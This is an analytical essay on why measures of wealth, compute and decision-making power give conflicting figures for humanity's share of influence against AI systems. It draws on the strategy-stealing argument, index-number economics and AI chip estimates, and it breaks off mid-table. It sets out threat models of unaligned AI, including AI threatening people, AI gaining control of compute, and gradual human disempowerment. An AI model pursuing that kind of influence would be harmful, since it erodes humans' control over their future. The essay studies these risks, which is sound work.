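# Why Different Measures of Influence Disagree about Humanity's Retained Share

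## What it would mean for humanity to keep its share of influence

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want. One standard for its success is that the future goes about as well as it could. A more modest standard is that humans come out of the transition to advanced AI with roughly the share of influence over the future that they had going in. Influence here means the ability to affect what happens, whether it comes from money, machines, public office or anything else. To check whether humans have kept their share, we must first say what the total consists of. People who define the total differently can get very different percentages for the same world.

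### The 99-to-1 argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the modest standard in numbers. In his example, humans control 99% of the world's resources, and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people did not intend it to have, controls the other 1%. Christiano hoped that humans could then expect to shape at least 99% of the long-run outcome. If so, humanity would lose only a small share of the future if a few AI systems went wrong, and aligned AI would only have to keep pace with unaligned AI.

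The reasoning behind this hope comes from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* about an abstract game. Several players each choose an action, and the rules then divide a prize among them. No player's share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The division may depend on some fact about the environment that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

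If this game has 100 players, one unaligned AI and 99 humans, each human can copy the AI's policy by picking an action at random with the same probabilities as the AI. The 100 players are then interchangeable, so they all expect the same share, which must be 1/100 because the shares add up to 1. Together the humans expect 99/100, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. Taylor's general result is that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation. If the opponent is a group, the majority splits into groups of that size and each group copies the opponent's joint policy, so the majority never needs more coordination than the opponent has.

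The theorem is weaker than it first appears. The majority has to know the opponent's policy in order to copy it. The theorem also guarantees the majority only its proportional share, and for some sizes less: a commenter on the post pointed to games in which a coalition just short of two thirds of the players can get no more than half. It guarantees a minority nothing. Taylor constructed a symmetric game in which players share the prize if they pick the most popular action. A majority can agree on an action chosen at random from a very long list. Outsiders will hardly ever guess it, so the majority takes nearly everything.

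Copying a strategy is much harder in the world than in the game, where it is trivial, so applying the game's argument to the world requires a premise that Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, a group of humans of similar size could do something equivalent and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means imitating. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the idea with a hedge fund that has $1,000,000 and loses $100,000 of it to a competitor by mistake. The fund can divide the remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000, have each invest as the competitor does, and expect to keep 90% of the money. The plan fails if the competitor hides what it is doing or relies on a machine-learning model that the nine funds lack the engineers to build.

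Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. In one, an unaligned AI might threaten to kill people, and humans may have no equivalent threat against something less fragile than they are. Christiano presented the assumption mostly as something to grant for the sake of argument and as a condition that research could aim to make true. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that the discussion conflated the claim that humans can match the AI's influence with the claim that matching it would lead to an acceptable future, which also depends on how humans use their influence.

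### Flexible influence

Christiano calls influence "flexible" when its holder can decide later what to use it for. Humans need this kind of influence because they have not settled what they want from the long-run future. An AI with a fixed goal can instead spend its resources on that goal directly. In the standard example, an AI wants as many paperclips as possible. If it holds 10% of the world's resources and turns them all into paperclips, humans have lost 10%, but the paperclips do not help it take the remaining 90%. In the comment thread, Christiano phrased the matching instruction to an AI as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want".

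*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) uses a very similar notion of power, taken from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. On this definition, power is roughly whatever is useful to many different agents with many different goals. Bales's examples are money, computing technology and technology for generating energy. The definition is sensible, but the same event can still affect different agents' power differently. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that an AI's power might grow if all humans were dead, while humanity's would not.

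People might care more about how much they have than about their share, so the standard's focus on a share needs explaining. In an answer quoted in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Christiano says that a rising China makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict, and that AI would probably raise humans' absolute wealth in the same way, but that people also care about "our fraction of influence over the future". The post expresses uncertainty about why the fraction should matter, but suggests it may be because influence is zero-sum and resources are finite, so a smaller fraction eventually means less in total.

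Someone's wealth can grow a great deal while their share of the total shrinks. If two investors start with $50 each, and one doubles the money every year while the other triples it, the slower investor has $1,600 after five years. That is 32 times the original sum, but only about 12% of their combined wealth. After ten years, the slower investor's share is under 2%. Similarly, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes an AI whose task is to increase an overall measure of human power, and lists growing inequality in power between individual humans and AI systems as a possible side effect.

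### Resources do not come in one size

The strategy-stealing assumption refers to a group of similar *size* and a similar *amount* of influence. Taylor's game defines both quantities: size is the number of players, and the amount of influence is a share of a prize, where the shares add up to 1. The hedge fund example uses dollars. There is no such unit for "99% of the world's resources", although the percentage suggests one.

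If the AI holds 1% of every resource, humans can divide their land, chips and power stations into 99 identical bundles, each matching the AI's, and the copying argument works. If the AI instead holds 5% of the world's computing capacity and 0.5% of its land, humans have enough computing capacity for 19 matching groups and enough land for 199. They can therefore form only 19 groups that match the AI in both resources, each with some land to spare. If the spare land does no harm, the argument supports an expected human share of 19/20, or 95%, which is the lower of the two human shares. If the AI holds 80% of the computing capacity and still 0.5% of the land, humans cannot form even one matching group. They hold 99.5% of the land but are a minority by computing capacity, and Taylor's theorem does not guarantee a minority any share.

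An economist would naturally reply that humans could sell land and buy chips, so market value puts every resource on a common scale. This is reasonable as long as someone is willing to sell, but humanity's measured share then depends on which prices are used to weight the resources.

Christiano's comments suggest a different solution, in which the AI that people deploy would learn from a still smarter one. The smarter AI's "valuations of resources" would reflect everything unaligned AIs know about which resources will be helpful. The deployed AI could then start buying chips early, even if no one had agreed on an exchange rate between chips and land. This would help humans decide what to gather, but it would not let an outside observer check whether they still have 99%. The value of a resource also depends on its use, which humans with flexible influence have not yet decided.

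### Four things to count, and three choices

Four measures of influence come up most often. *Wealth* is the market value of assets. *Compute* is the capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems. *Energy* matters because chips, factories and people all need it. *Political or decision-making power* is the ability to settle laws, budgets, orders and appointments, and it is the hardest of the four to quantify. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They propose tracking the size of the smallest decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle an outcome if they act together, and how many of those members are human.

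Any figure for the human share of these things depends on three choices: what to count, what unit to use, and who gets the credit. Compute could be measured by the number of chips or the operations they perform per second, and energy by what power stations produce in a year or what they could produce at full load. Credit can also be assigned in different ways. If a pension fund owns a chip that sits in a cloud company's building and runs whatever an AI system schedules on it, an accountant would credit the chip to humans, but someone interested in who directs it might credit it to the AI.

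*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical paper about a person who acts on an AI's advice, first defines power and sets conditions that a measure of it must meet. One condition is that the measure should track steering (the ability to change outcomes) rather than luck (how good the available outcomes already are). Wealth can fail this test, because a person whose fortune an AI invests well, but who could not redirect it, has excellent prospects and steers very little.

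In an imagined world where the choices matter, humans start with 99% on every measure. Some decades later, they still own nearly all companies and equipment, but AI systems decide what most of the chips run, and a little over half of the consequential decisions still depend on what some person chooses.

| What is counted | Unit | Who gets the credit | Human share at the start | Human share later |
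|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Market value in dollars | The legal owner | 99% | 95% |
| Compute | Operations per second | Whoever decides what the chips run | 99% | 20% |
| Decisions | Number of consequential decisions | Whoever's choice settles the outcome | 99% | 55% |

Whether humanity has kept its share of influence depends on the measure. It has kept nearly all of its share if influence is measured by wealth, but it has lost almost half if influence is measured by decisions, and it has clearly not kept its share if influence is measured by compute.

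An index number is a single figure that summarises quantities of different things. INSEE's *Composite index number* gives the example of a consumer price index, which summarises the prices of 1,000 varieties of products. Economists can build an index number in several ways, and *A short course on index numbers*, from a United Nations statistics institute, says there is no unique way to separate a change in value into a price part and a quantity part.

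A weight is the number that sets how much a component counts towards the total. In a price index, the weights come from what people spend on each product. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo write in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* that, in composite indicators more generally, a weight is supposed to express how important a variable is.

Changing only the weights, and nothing about the imagined world itself, greatly changes the human share. It is about 57% with equal weights, 83.5% when wealth has a weight of 80% and the other two measures have 10% each, and 31% when compute has the 80% instead.

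### Disagreements about facts, method and what matters

Two people who dispute whether humanity has kept its share may be having any of three different arguments, and it helps to know which.

A *factual* disagreement is about how things stand or what would happen. For example, people might disagree about how many chips AI systems direct, or whether those chips would be switched to other work if their owners ordered it. Evidence could settle such disagreements, at least in principle.

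People can have a *methodological* disagreement even when they agree on all the facts. One person might count chips while another counts operations per second, or one might use this year's prices and another last decade's. They can often resolve the disagreement by saying what they want the figure for. For example, someone who wants to know how much AI research humans could carry out has a reason to prefer operations per second to the number of chips.

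An *evaluative* disagreement is about what matters, and more data will not resolve it. Bales separates three things that people might mean by human disempowerment. Domination is AI systems holding illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is people losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The 95% in the wealth row is decent evidence against incapacitation, at least if ordinary people own some of that wealth, but poor evidence about disenfranchisement. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment in a way that keeps this distinction, so humanity could suffer it while surviving and prospering materially.

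Real disputes mix these kinds. One example is the debate over gradual disempowerment, the worry that humans could lose influence bit by bit without any AI seizing power. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* finds the economic part of the case unconvincing, because some humans will by default go on owning capital that earns a significant income, and superhuman AI can invest that income for them. A critic might doubt that the property rights will last, which is a factual objection. Another might accept that they will last but object that living on a well-managed portfolio is not the kind of influence worth keeping, and that objection needs a different answer.

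Value judgments can also look like technical choices. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) warned that the selection of components and weights in a composite indicator could become a target of political challenge. In the imagined world, someone might describe giving wealth a weight of 80% as a detail of method, but that choice accounts for the entire difference between 57% and 83.5%.

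## How the choice of prices changes a share when holdings stay the same

Market value puts land and computer chips on one scale, but relative prices change over the decades, and the price of computing has changed more than most. A small example shows how much a share can depend on which year's prices are used.

Suppose humans hold 95 units of conventional capital, such as buildings and factories, and 50 units of compute. AI systems hold 5 units of conventional capital and 950 of compute. (How to define a unit of compute is a separate problem.) Conventional capital has always cost 1 per unit. Compute once cost 1 per unit and now costs 0.01.

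| | Conventional capital | Compute | Value at old prices | Value at current prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95 | 50 | 145 | 95.5 |
| AI systems | 5 | 950 | 955 | 14.5 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 110 |
| Human share | 95% | 5% | 13% | 87% |

If the price of compute falls so far that the AI systems' holdings lose more than 98% of their market value, the human share of the world's wealth rises from 13% to 87%, even though nobody has bought, sold or built anything.

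The percentage moves so far because the two sides own such different things. The human share of total value is a weighted average of the 95% that humans hold of conventional capital and the 5% that they hold of compute, and each resource's weight is its part of total value. At the old prices, compute makes up 1,000 of the 1,100, so the average is close to 5%. At current prices it makes up 10 of the 110, so the average is close to 95%. If compute costs p, the human share is

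(95 + 50p) / (100 + 1,000p)

which equals 50% when p is 0.1. No price can take the share outside the range from 5% to 95%, and if humans held the same percentage of both resources, the price would make no difference at all.

At current prices, humans hold 87% of the total value, or 6.6 times as much as the AI systems, so humans who could trade freely at those prices could afford six copies of everything the AI systems own. By the copying argument, six human groups facing one AI group of the same size can expect 6/7 of the prize, or 86%. At the old prices, humans could afford less than a sixth of one copy. Current prices are therefore the natural ones to use when asking whether humans could buy enough to match the AI systems.

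Using the old price also has some merit, because a chip runs the same programs after its price falls. If the AI systems' 950 units were enough to design new medicines or weapons before, they still are.

Averaging the two answers doesn't settle the human share, because the average depends on which old prices are used. The ratio of human to AI holdings is 95.5/14.5, or about 6.59, at current prices and 145/955, or about 0.152, at the old ones. These two ratios multiply to exactly 1, so their geometric mean (the square root of the product) is also 1, which gives a human share of 50%. If the old prices came from a still earlier time, when compute cost 10, the same averaging would give a human share of 39% for the same holdings.

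### Four formulas

The averaging above uses a formula from statisticians, who have long had to add up unlike things whose prices change. They usually measure how much the quantity of everything in an economy has grown between two dates. To show how their formulas work, we can give the same holdings a more realistic history in which quantities change too.

Suppose that there was only a hundredth as much compute when it cost 1, with humans holding 0.5 units and AI systems holding 9.5. As the price fell, both sides bought proportionately more, so the market value of their compute never changed. Conventional capital also stayed the same. The human share of wealth therefore remained at 87% throughout, and anyone tracking only that share would miss the hundredfold growth in the AI systems' compute.

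The four standard formulas give very different figures for how much the world's total resources grew. In the table, p is a price, q is a quantity, and s is a resource's share of total value. The subscript 0 marks the earlier date and 1 the later date, and Σ means a sum over all resources.

| Index | Formula | What it assumes | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ | The earlier prices are the right weights for both dates | 10-fold |
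| Paasche | Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀ | The later prices are the right weights for both dates | 1.1-fold |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | Both price lists have an equal claim | 3.3-fold |
| Törnqvist | exp[Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) ln(q₁/q₀)] | A resource's growth counts in proportion to its average share of total value | 1.5-fold |

The Laspeyres figure is 1,100/110, and the Paasche figure is 110/100.1. Only compute grew. It grew 100-fold and made up one eleventh of total value at both dates, so the Törnqvist index is 100 to the power 1/11, or about 1.5.

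Economists generally prefer the Fisher and Törnqvist indexes, partly because both treat the two dates alike. W. Erwin Diewert's 1976 article "Exact and Superlative Index Numbers" gave a deeper reason. Suppose buyers always choose the best bundle of goods they can afford, and a mathematical function describes how much they value each bundle. An index is *exact* for that function if it gives the true change in how well off the buyers are, using only prices and quantities. The Laspeyres index is exact for buyers who purchase goods in fixed proportions whatever the prices, like someone who buys one left shoe for every right shoe, but real buyers switch towards goods that have become cheaper. Diewert showed that the Fisher and Törnqvist indexes are each exact for a function flexible enough to approximate a very wide range of preferences, including ones that allow switching. He called indexes with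 this property *superlative*. The argument also applies to a firm that combines inputs to make a product.

Diewert's argument assumes that both sides have the same preferences and that somebody chose each bundle at the prices attached to it. Humans and AI systems may want different things, and in the original example nobody chose the present holdings at the old prices. So economists' good opinion of the Fisher formula is not a reason to trust the 50% figure.

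### How cheap computers inflated American growth

The gap between a 10-fold and a 1.1-fold increase may look like a product of invented numbers. But the United States ran into the same problem in its official statistics. Until 1996, the Commerce Department calculated real GDP, meaning output with the effect of inflation removed, by valuing every year's output at the prices of one base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, recalculated growth for 1998 in this way with four different base years. (NIPA stands for the National Income and Product Accounts, the official American figures.)

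| Prices used | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

All four rows cover the same American output in 1998. Computers had become much cheaper, and production of them was growing very fast. At 1970 prices, each additional computer was worth an enormous amount, so the computer industry dominated measured growth. Buyers tend to switch towards whatever is getting cheaper, so old prices tend to give the most weight to the goods whose production grows fastest. Economists call this substitution bias.

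The bias reverses when the base year comes after the period being measured. Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, reports that American manufacturing grew 1.7% a year between 1977 and 1987 at 1987 prices, but 2.7% a year when statisticians kept the prices up to date.

Shares, like growth rates, depend on which year's prices are used to calculate them. Whelan looked at the share of American businesses' 1998 equipment investment that went on information-processing equipment. It was 34% in dollars actually spent, 48% at 1992 prices and 85% at 1960 prices. Someone could have cited the 85% to show that information technology had taken over American investment, or the 34% to play it down, without getting a fact wrong. Whelan thought neither of the fixed-price figures was particularly meaningful.

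The Commerce Department used to deal with the problem by moving the base year forward every five years. This improved the figures for recent growth but worsened those for earlier years, and it led to predictable revisions. Whelan also had a more basic objection to fixed prices: "What's so special about year b?" The same question applies to any measure of humanity's share that uses, say, 2020 prices because the record happens to begin in that year.

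### Chaining, and why the parts stop adding up

In 1996 the Commerce Department adopted chaining as a remedy. To compare 1998 with 1970, statisticians calculate a Fisher index between each year and the year before, using only the prices of those two years, and then multiply the indexes together.

Jones explains the effect with an economy that produces only computers and oranges, where consumers spend half their income on each. Computer output grows by 10% a year, and orange output does not grow. With fixed prices, measured growth starts at about 5% and rises towards 10% as oranges' share of measured output shrinks towards zero, although people still spend half their income on them. With chaining, growth stays at about 5% every year.

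Chaining also narrows the gap between the formulas' results. In the invented history above, the Laspeyres and Paasche figures for total growth were 10 and 1.1. Splitting the hundredfold fall in the price of compute into ten equal steps and chaining them brings the two figures to 1.68 and 1.41. The Fisher index falls from 3.3 to 1.54, very close to the Törnqvist figure of 1.52. Whelan describes the Törnqvist index as a very close approximation to the Fisher index. That is right for the year-to-year changes statisticians normally deal with, but the approximation can be very poor for a single hundredfold jump.

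Measuring humanity's share as a share of a chained total has a serious drawback, because the parts of a chained total generally don't add up to the whole. Real consumption, investment, government spending and net exports sum to real GDP when prices are fixed, but with chaining they generally do so only in the reference year, when statisticians set every real figure equal to its dollar value.

The invented history shows how bad this can get. With the earlier date as the reference and each series chained in very small steps, human holdings grow from 95.5 to 98. The AI systems' holdings grow from 14.5 to 296, since compute makes up about two thirds of their value and grows a hundredfold. The total grows from 110 to only 167. Dividing each part by the total gives humans a "real share" of 59% and AI systems one of 177%. With the later date as the reference, the same division gives 87% and 13%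 at that date.

The ratio of a chained real component to its chained total can be calculated correctly, but it isn't a share, because the components don't generally add up to the total. In the American data, with 1992 as the reference year, Whelan added up the 24 categories of equipment investment and got a sum 15% larger than the chained total for 1998 and 46% larger for 1960. Jones points out that if chips keep getting cheaper, the ratio of real equipment and software investment to real GDP might one day exceed one.

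Both economists recommend going back to current dollars for questions about shares. A share of current value must lie between 0 and 100%, and it shows what part of each dollar goes where. On their advice, humanity's share in the example would be 87%. This measure works well for spending, but it stayed at 87% while the AI systems' compute grew a hundredfold, so it misses a change that someone worried about influence would want to know about.

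Whelan also suggests calculating how much each part contributed to growth, which can be done with chained data. Information-processing equipment accounted for 51% of the growth in real equipment investment between 1960 and 1980, and for 63% between 1980 and 1998. In the invented history, only compute grew, and AI systems acquired 940.5 of the 990 new units, so they account for 95% of the growth whatever prices we use. This figure would be useful alongside the wealth share but can't replace it, because it leaves out who holds the old resources.

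### Comparing holders instead of years

Prices differ between countries at the same date, just as they differ between dates in one country. In poor countries, haircuts and housing are usually cheap compared with imported machines, and people use a lot of them relative to machines. If we value a poor country's output at a rich country's prices, the haircuts and housing become more expensive and its economy looks larger.

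An economy tends to look larger when we value it at another economy's prices, because people use more of what is cheap where they live. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied how the choice of prices affected measures of Soviet machinery output.

Suppose instead that the two prices in the opening example arise because humans and AI systems hardly trade with each other. Compute costs 0.01 among AI systems, where it is plentiful, and 1 among humans, where it is scarce. Each side then holds the larger share at the other's prices. Humans hold 87% of the total value at the AI systems' prices and 13% at human prices.

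The Fisher formula makes more sense here than it did with two dates, since each price list belongs to one of the parties. Both it and the Törnqvist formula give 50%. If the two sides trade in one market and both pay 0.01, there is only one price list, so the Laspeyres and Paasche comparisons coincide and the Fisher formula gives 87%. The Törnqvist formula gives 73%, because the holdings are too different for it to stay close to the Fisher figure. The 50% figure is therefore a reasonable summary for two separate economies but not for a single market, where it would include a price that nobody pays any more.

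The best-known real case is the comparison between China's output and that of the United States. Economists can convert both to dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parities, which are conversion rates that adjust for differences in what the same goods cost in each country.

Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) released in October, gives American output for 2026 as $32.64 trillion at market exchange rates and Chinese output as $21.55 trillion. World output is just over $128 trillion, so the United States has about 25% of it and China about 17%. At purchasing power parity, China has the larger share, with 19.6% of world output in 2025 against 14.6% for the United States, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April. The American economy is therefore about 50% larger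 than China's at market rates but about 25% smaller at purchasing power parity. The one-year difference between the two sets of figures explains very little of this gap.

Local prices account for most of the gap. When economists convert output at market exchange rates, high local prices raise North America's share of the world total by nearly ten percentage points and the share of high-income economies as a group by nearly sixteen. These figures come from the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, part of an international programme that collects prices to calculate purchasing power parities.

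Even the measured growth of the world economy depends on the choice of prices. In April, the IMF projected that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026 if countries are weighted using purchasing power parities, and by 2.6% if they are weighted using market exchange rates. The first figure is higher because poorer economies are growing faster and purchasing power parities give them more weight.

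Economists have not settled on one of these as the true size of an economy, and they don't need to, because each suits different questions. Purchasing power parity is better for comparing living standards or working out how many teachers and soldiers a government can pay at home. To estimate how much oil or how many foreign chips it can buy, market rates are better because the sellers charge world prices. Similarly, humanity's wealth share at current prices is a sensible measure of what humans could buy, but it is misleading when treated as a measure of what humans, or AI systems, could do.

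### How fast the gap could open

Most goods in history would have taken a long time to fall a hundredfold in price, as in the example, but AI may get cheaper faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured what they call the price of thought. They used five benchmarks, or standard tests of AI performance, in mathematics, science and games such as chess. For each one, they found the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different times over the past three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

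At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about 11 months and a hundredfold fall takes about 22. If the price in the example fell this fast and holdings did not change, humanity's wealth share would rise from 13% to 50% in less than a year, and to 87% within two years. A comparison that used two-year-old prices would give the opposite impression of who holds most of the world's resources.

Some prices fell even faster. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops by about 66% in the first quarter, and the quarterly fall slows to 32% after two years. Part of the early drop may come from companies charging a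 premium until competitors catch up.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which would stretch the hundredfold fall to between two and three years. It also cites figures from Erol and colleagues that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to about 24-fold on another.

These figures reflect better software as well as cheaper hardware, since a smaller and better-designed model can now match the score of a large old one, so they are not chip prices. Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI performance has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. If that means a hundredfold fall takes six times as long for compute, it takes nearly eleven years. The gap in the example would then open in two years if the AI systems' 950 units are a capacity to do a given standard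 of work, but in eleven if they are chips.

The prices may also not reflect costs. One reader commented on the post that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so customers may be paying less than the service costs to provide. If so, part of the fall in price is due to a subsidy that could end. The price of AI work would then rise and humanity's measured wealth share would fall, without any change in what the machines can do.

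### What prices leave out

Even an up-to-date price applies only at the margin, to the next unit that somebody buys or sells. At current prices, humans could apparently afford six copies of the AI systems' holdings, but that would take 5,700 units of compute, and the whole world has 1,000. To match the AI systems' holdings just once, humans would need 900 more units. At 0.01 each, these would cost 9 of their 95 units of conventional capital, but if the buying drove the price up to 0.1, they would cost 90. Calculating the human share as 87% means assuming that such purchases would leave the price unchanged, which is fair only if factories can produce far more compute at the same cost or the AI systems are willing to sell theirs.

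For the same reason, a low price is a poor measure of how much depends on the whole stock. All the compute in the example is worth 10 units of conventional capital, but losing all of it could do far more damage than losing 10 buildings, especially if compute is a bottleneck.

Votes and legal authority have no market price. Selling a vote is a crime in most democracies, and no one can lawfully buy a judge's power to issue an order or a parliament's right to set taxes. A price index omits them, which in effect gives them a weight of zero. In the example, humans hold 87% at current prices whether they fill every seat in every parliament or have been shut out of government completely.

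Using hypothetical bribes to fill in a missing price can greatly undervalue control of a government. Suppose voters in some country would each take $50 for their vote and 20 million votes make a majority. The price of controlling the government would then be $1 billion, although the government might spend several hundred times that every year. The estimate is too low because a single vote almost never changes the result, so a voter gives up very little by selling it, but 20 million votes together decide who governs.

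By convention, national accountants also value many public services at what they cost to provide. A parliament that costs $1 billion a year to run would then count for $1 billion, even if its members had stopped reading the laws and passed whatever an AI system drafted.

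## How the choice of units changes humanity's share of compute and energy

A chip performs the same operations whatever it costs, but there are many kinds of chip, so anyone totaling compute in physical units must still decide how much each kind counts.

Suppose humans hold three million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and AI systems hold one million of Google's TPUv7 chips. Humans then have 75% of the chips. By the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* and You, Somala and Edelman's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (2025), a TPUv7 performs about 3.5 times as many operations per second as a Trainium2, so humans have only 46% of the operations. They are back in the majority, with 54%, if we count memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory. (The makers rate a TPUv7 at about 7.4 terabytes a second and a Trainium2 at about 2.9.)

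If we divide both sides' operations by the speed of a reference chip, the human share is still 46%. The share changes only when the new unit changes how much one kind of chip counts relative to another. Conversion rates between chips therefore weight the chips in a compute share as prices weight assets in a wealth share.

### From chips to useful work

Counting chips is the simplest method, although people can disagree about what one chip is. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, its newest AI chips at the time, by October 2025. Epoch AI explains that Huang was counting dies, the pieces of silicon inside each package. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, so the same shipments amount to three million packages. A simple count also gives a chip from 2022 as much weight as a new one that is several times faster.

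*Operations per second* account for a chip's speed, but only at a stated precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. A chip can usually perform about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Epoch AI uses peak 8-bit operations because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers. It then divides by the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, to get *H100-equivalents*. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million TPUv7s come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

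Chips rarely reach their rated speeds. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared a theoretical model of Nvidia chips' performance with 111 test runs. The model best matched the tests when it assumed that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated operations per second and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth.

The *capacity to run AI agents* depends on memory as well as speed. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, so it accumulates a long record of instructions, files and earlier results. AI models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model can read all the tokens in the record in parallel, and the speed of the chip's operations limits how fast it does so. But the model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip must fetch from memory both the model and stored data computed from the record. This usually takes longer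 than the arithmetic. Long records also take up a lot of memory, and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes that operators must move some of the stored data to slower devices. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and the connections between them, as well as their operations per second.

*Useful work* is what most people care about, and it is the hardest to measure. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch estimated how much text the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a freely available Chinese model. The estimate was 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000. Tokens are also a poor unit of work, because a better model can solve a problem in fewer of them, and a token of spam counts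 as much as a token of a medical diagnosis.

### How Epoch AI estimates the stock

Chip makers seldom disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing. It splits this revenue among chip models using what executives tell investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips sold. Multiplying that number by the chip's rated speed gives the computing capacity.

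Even the physical total depends partly on prices. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Huang's public figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025, and the model gives 4.3 million. For Blackwell, his figure is 3 million and the model gives 2.5 million.

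The evidence for other makers is thinner. Epoch AI infers Google's purchases from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies its chips, and Amazon's partly from Amazon's own statements and satellite images of its data centres. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. You et al. found estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranging from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The total includes chips that buyers have received but not yet installed, as well as chips that owners have retired.

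Epoch AI estimated that chips sold by mid-2025 totalled about 12 million H100-equivalents, rising to about 20 million by the end of the year. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which brings it to about 31 million. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, or roughly 5% of the total. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023.

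Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large data centres have a combined 12 million H100-equivalents, about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. This would make the world total 44 million. However, the list includes data centres still under construction, so the 12 million and the 27% may not refer to the same sites. The lower figure of 31 million fits better with the 20 million at the end of 2025 and the growth since then.

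Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, compared with 2.6-fold for operations per second, mainly because newer chips make up most of the stock and their capacity for agents' work has increased more than their operations per second. Memory is part of the explanation. In May, Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch estimated that the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its operations per second 3.4-fold.

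The gap affects humanity's share if one side holds older chips. Suppose humans kept every chip sold before mid-2025 and AI systems received every chip sold in the following year. Humans would have 38% (1/2.6) of the operations per second. If the older chips were no better at running agents than before, humans would have 22% (1/4.6) of the agent capacity.

Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, and including other devices could change the total considerably. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 31 million H100-equivalents can perform 6.2 × 10²² operations per second. If three billion smartphones could each perform 10¹³, they would add 3 × 10²², about half as much as all the AI chips, and individuals would hold almost all of that added capacity.

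### Whether human brains belong in the total

Every total so far counts only chips. Crediting all of them to machines gives humans 0% of the world's compute, as it would have in 1950, when there were only a few computers and humans made all the decisions. Brains also process information, so there is a case for adding them.

To add the computing done by brains and chips, we need a conversion rate between them. Joseph Carlsmith estimated one in a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. One of the report's methods starts from the signals that cross the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of these signals occur each second, and allowing 1 to 100 operations for each gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations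 per second.

The table below is based on 8.2 billion people and 31 million H100-equivalents. Its last column assumes that the chip stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the population stays the same.

| Operations per second per brain | All human brains | AI chips' part of the total, mid-2026 | When chips would reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8.2 × 10²² | 43% | October 2026 |
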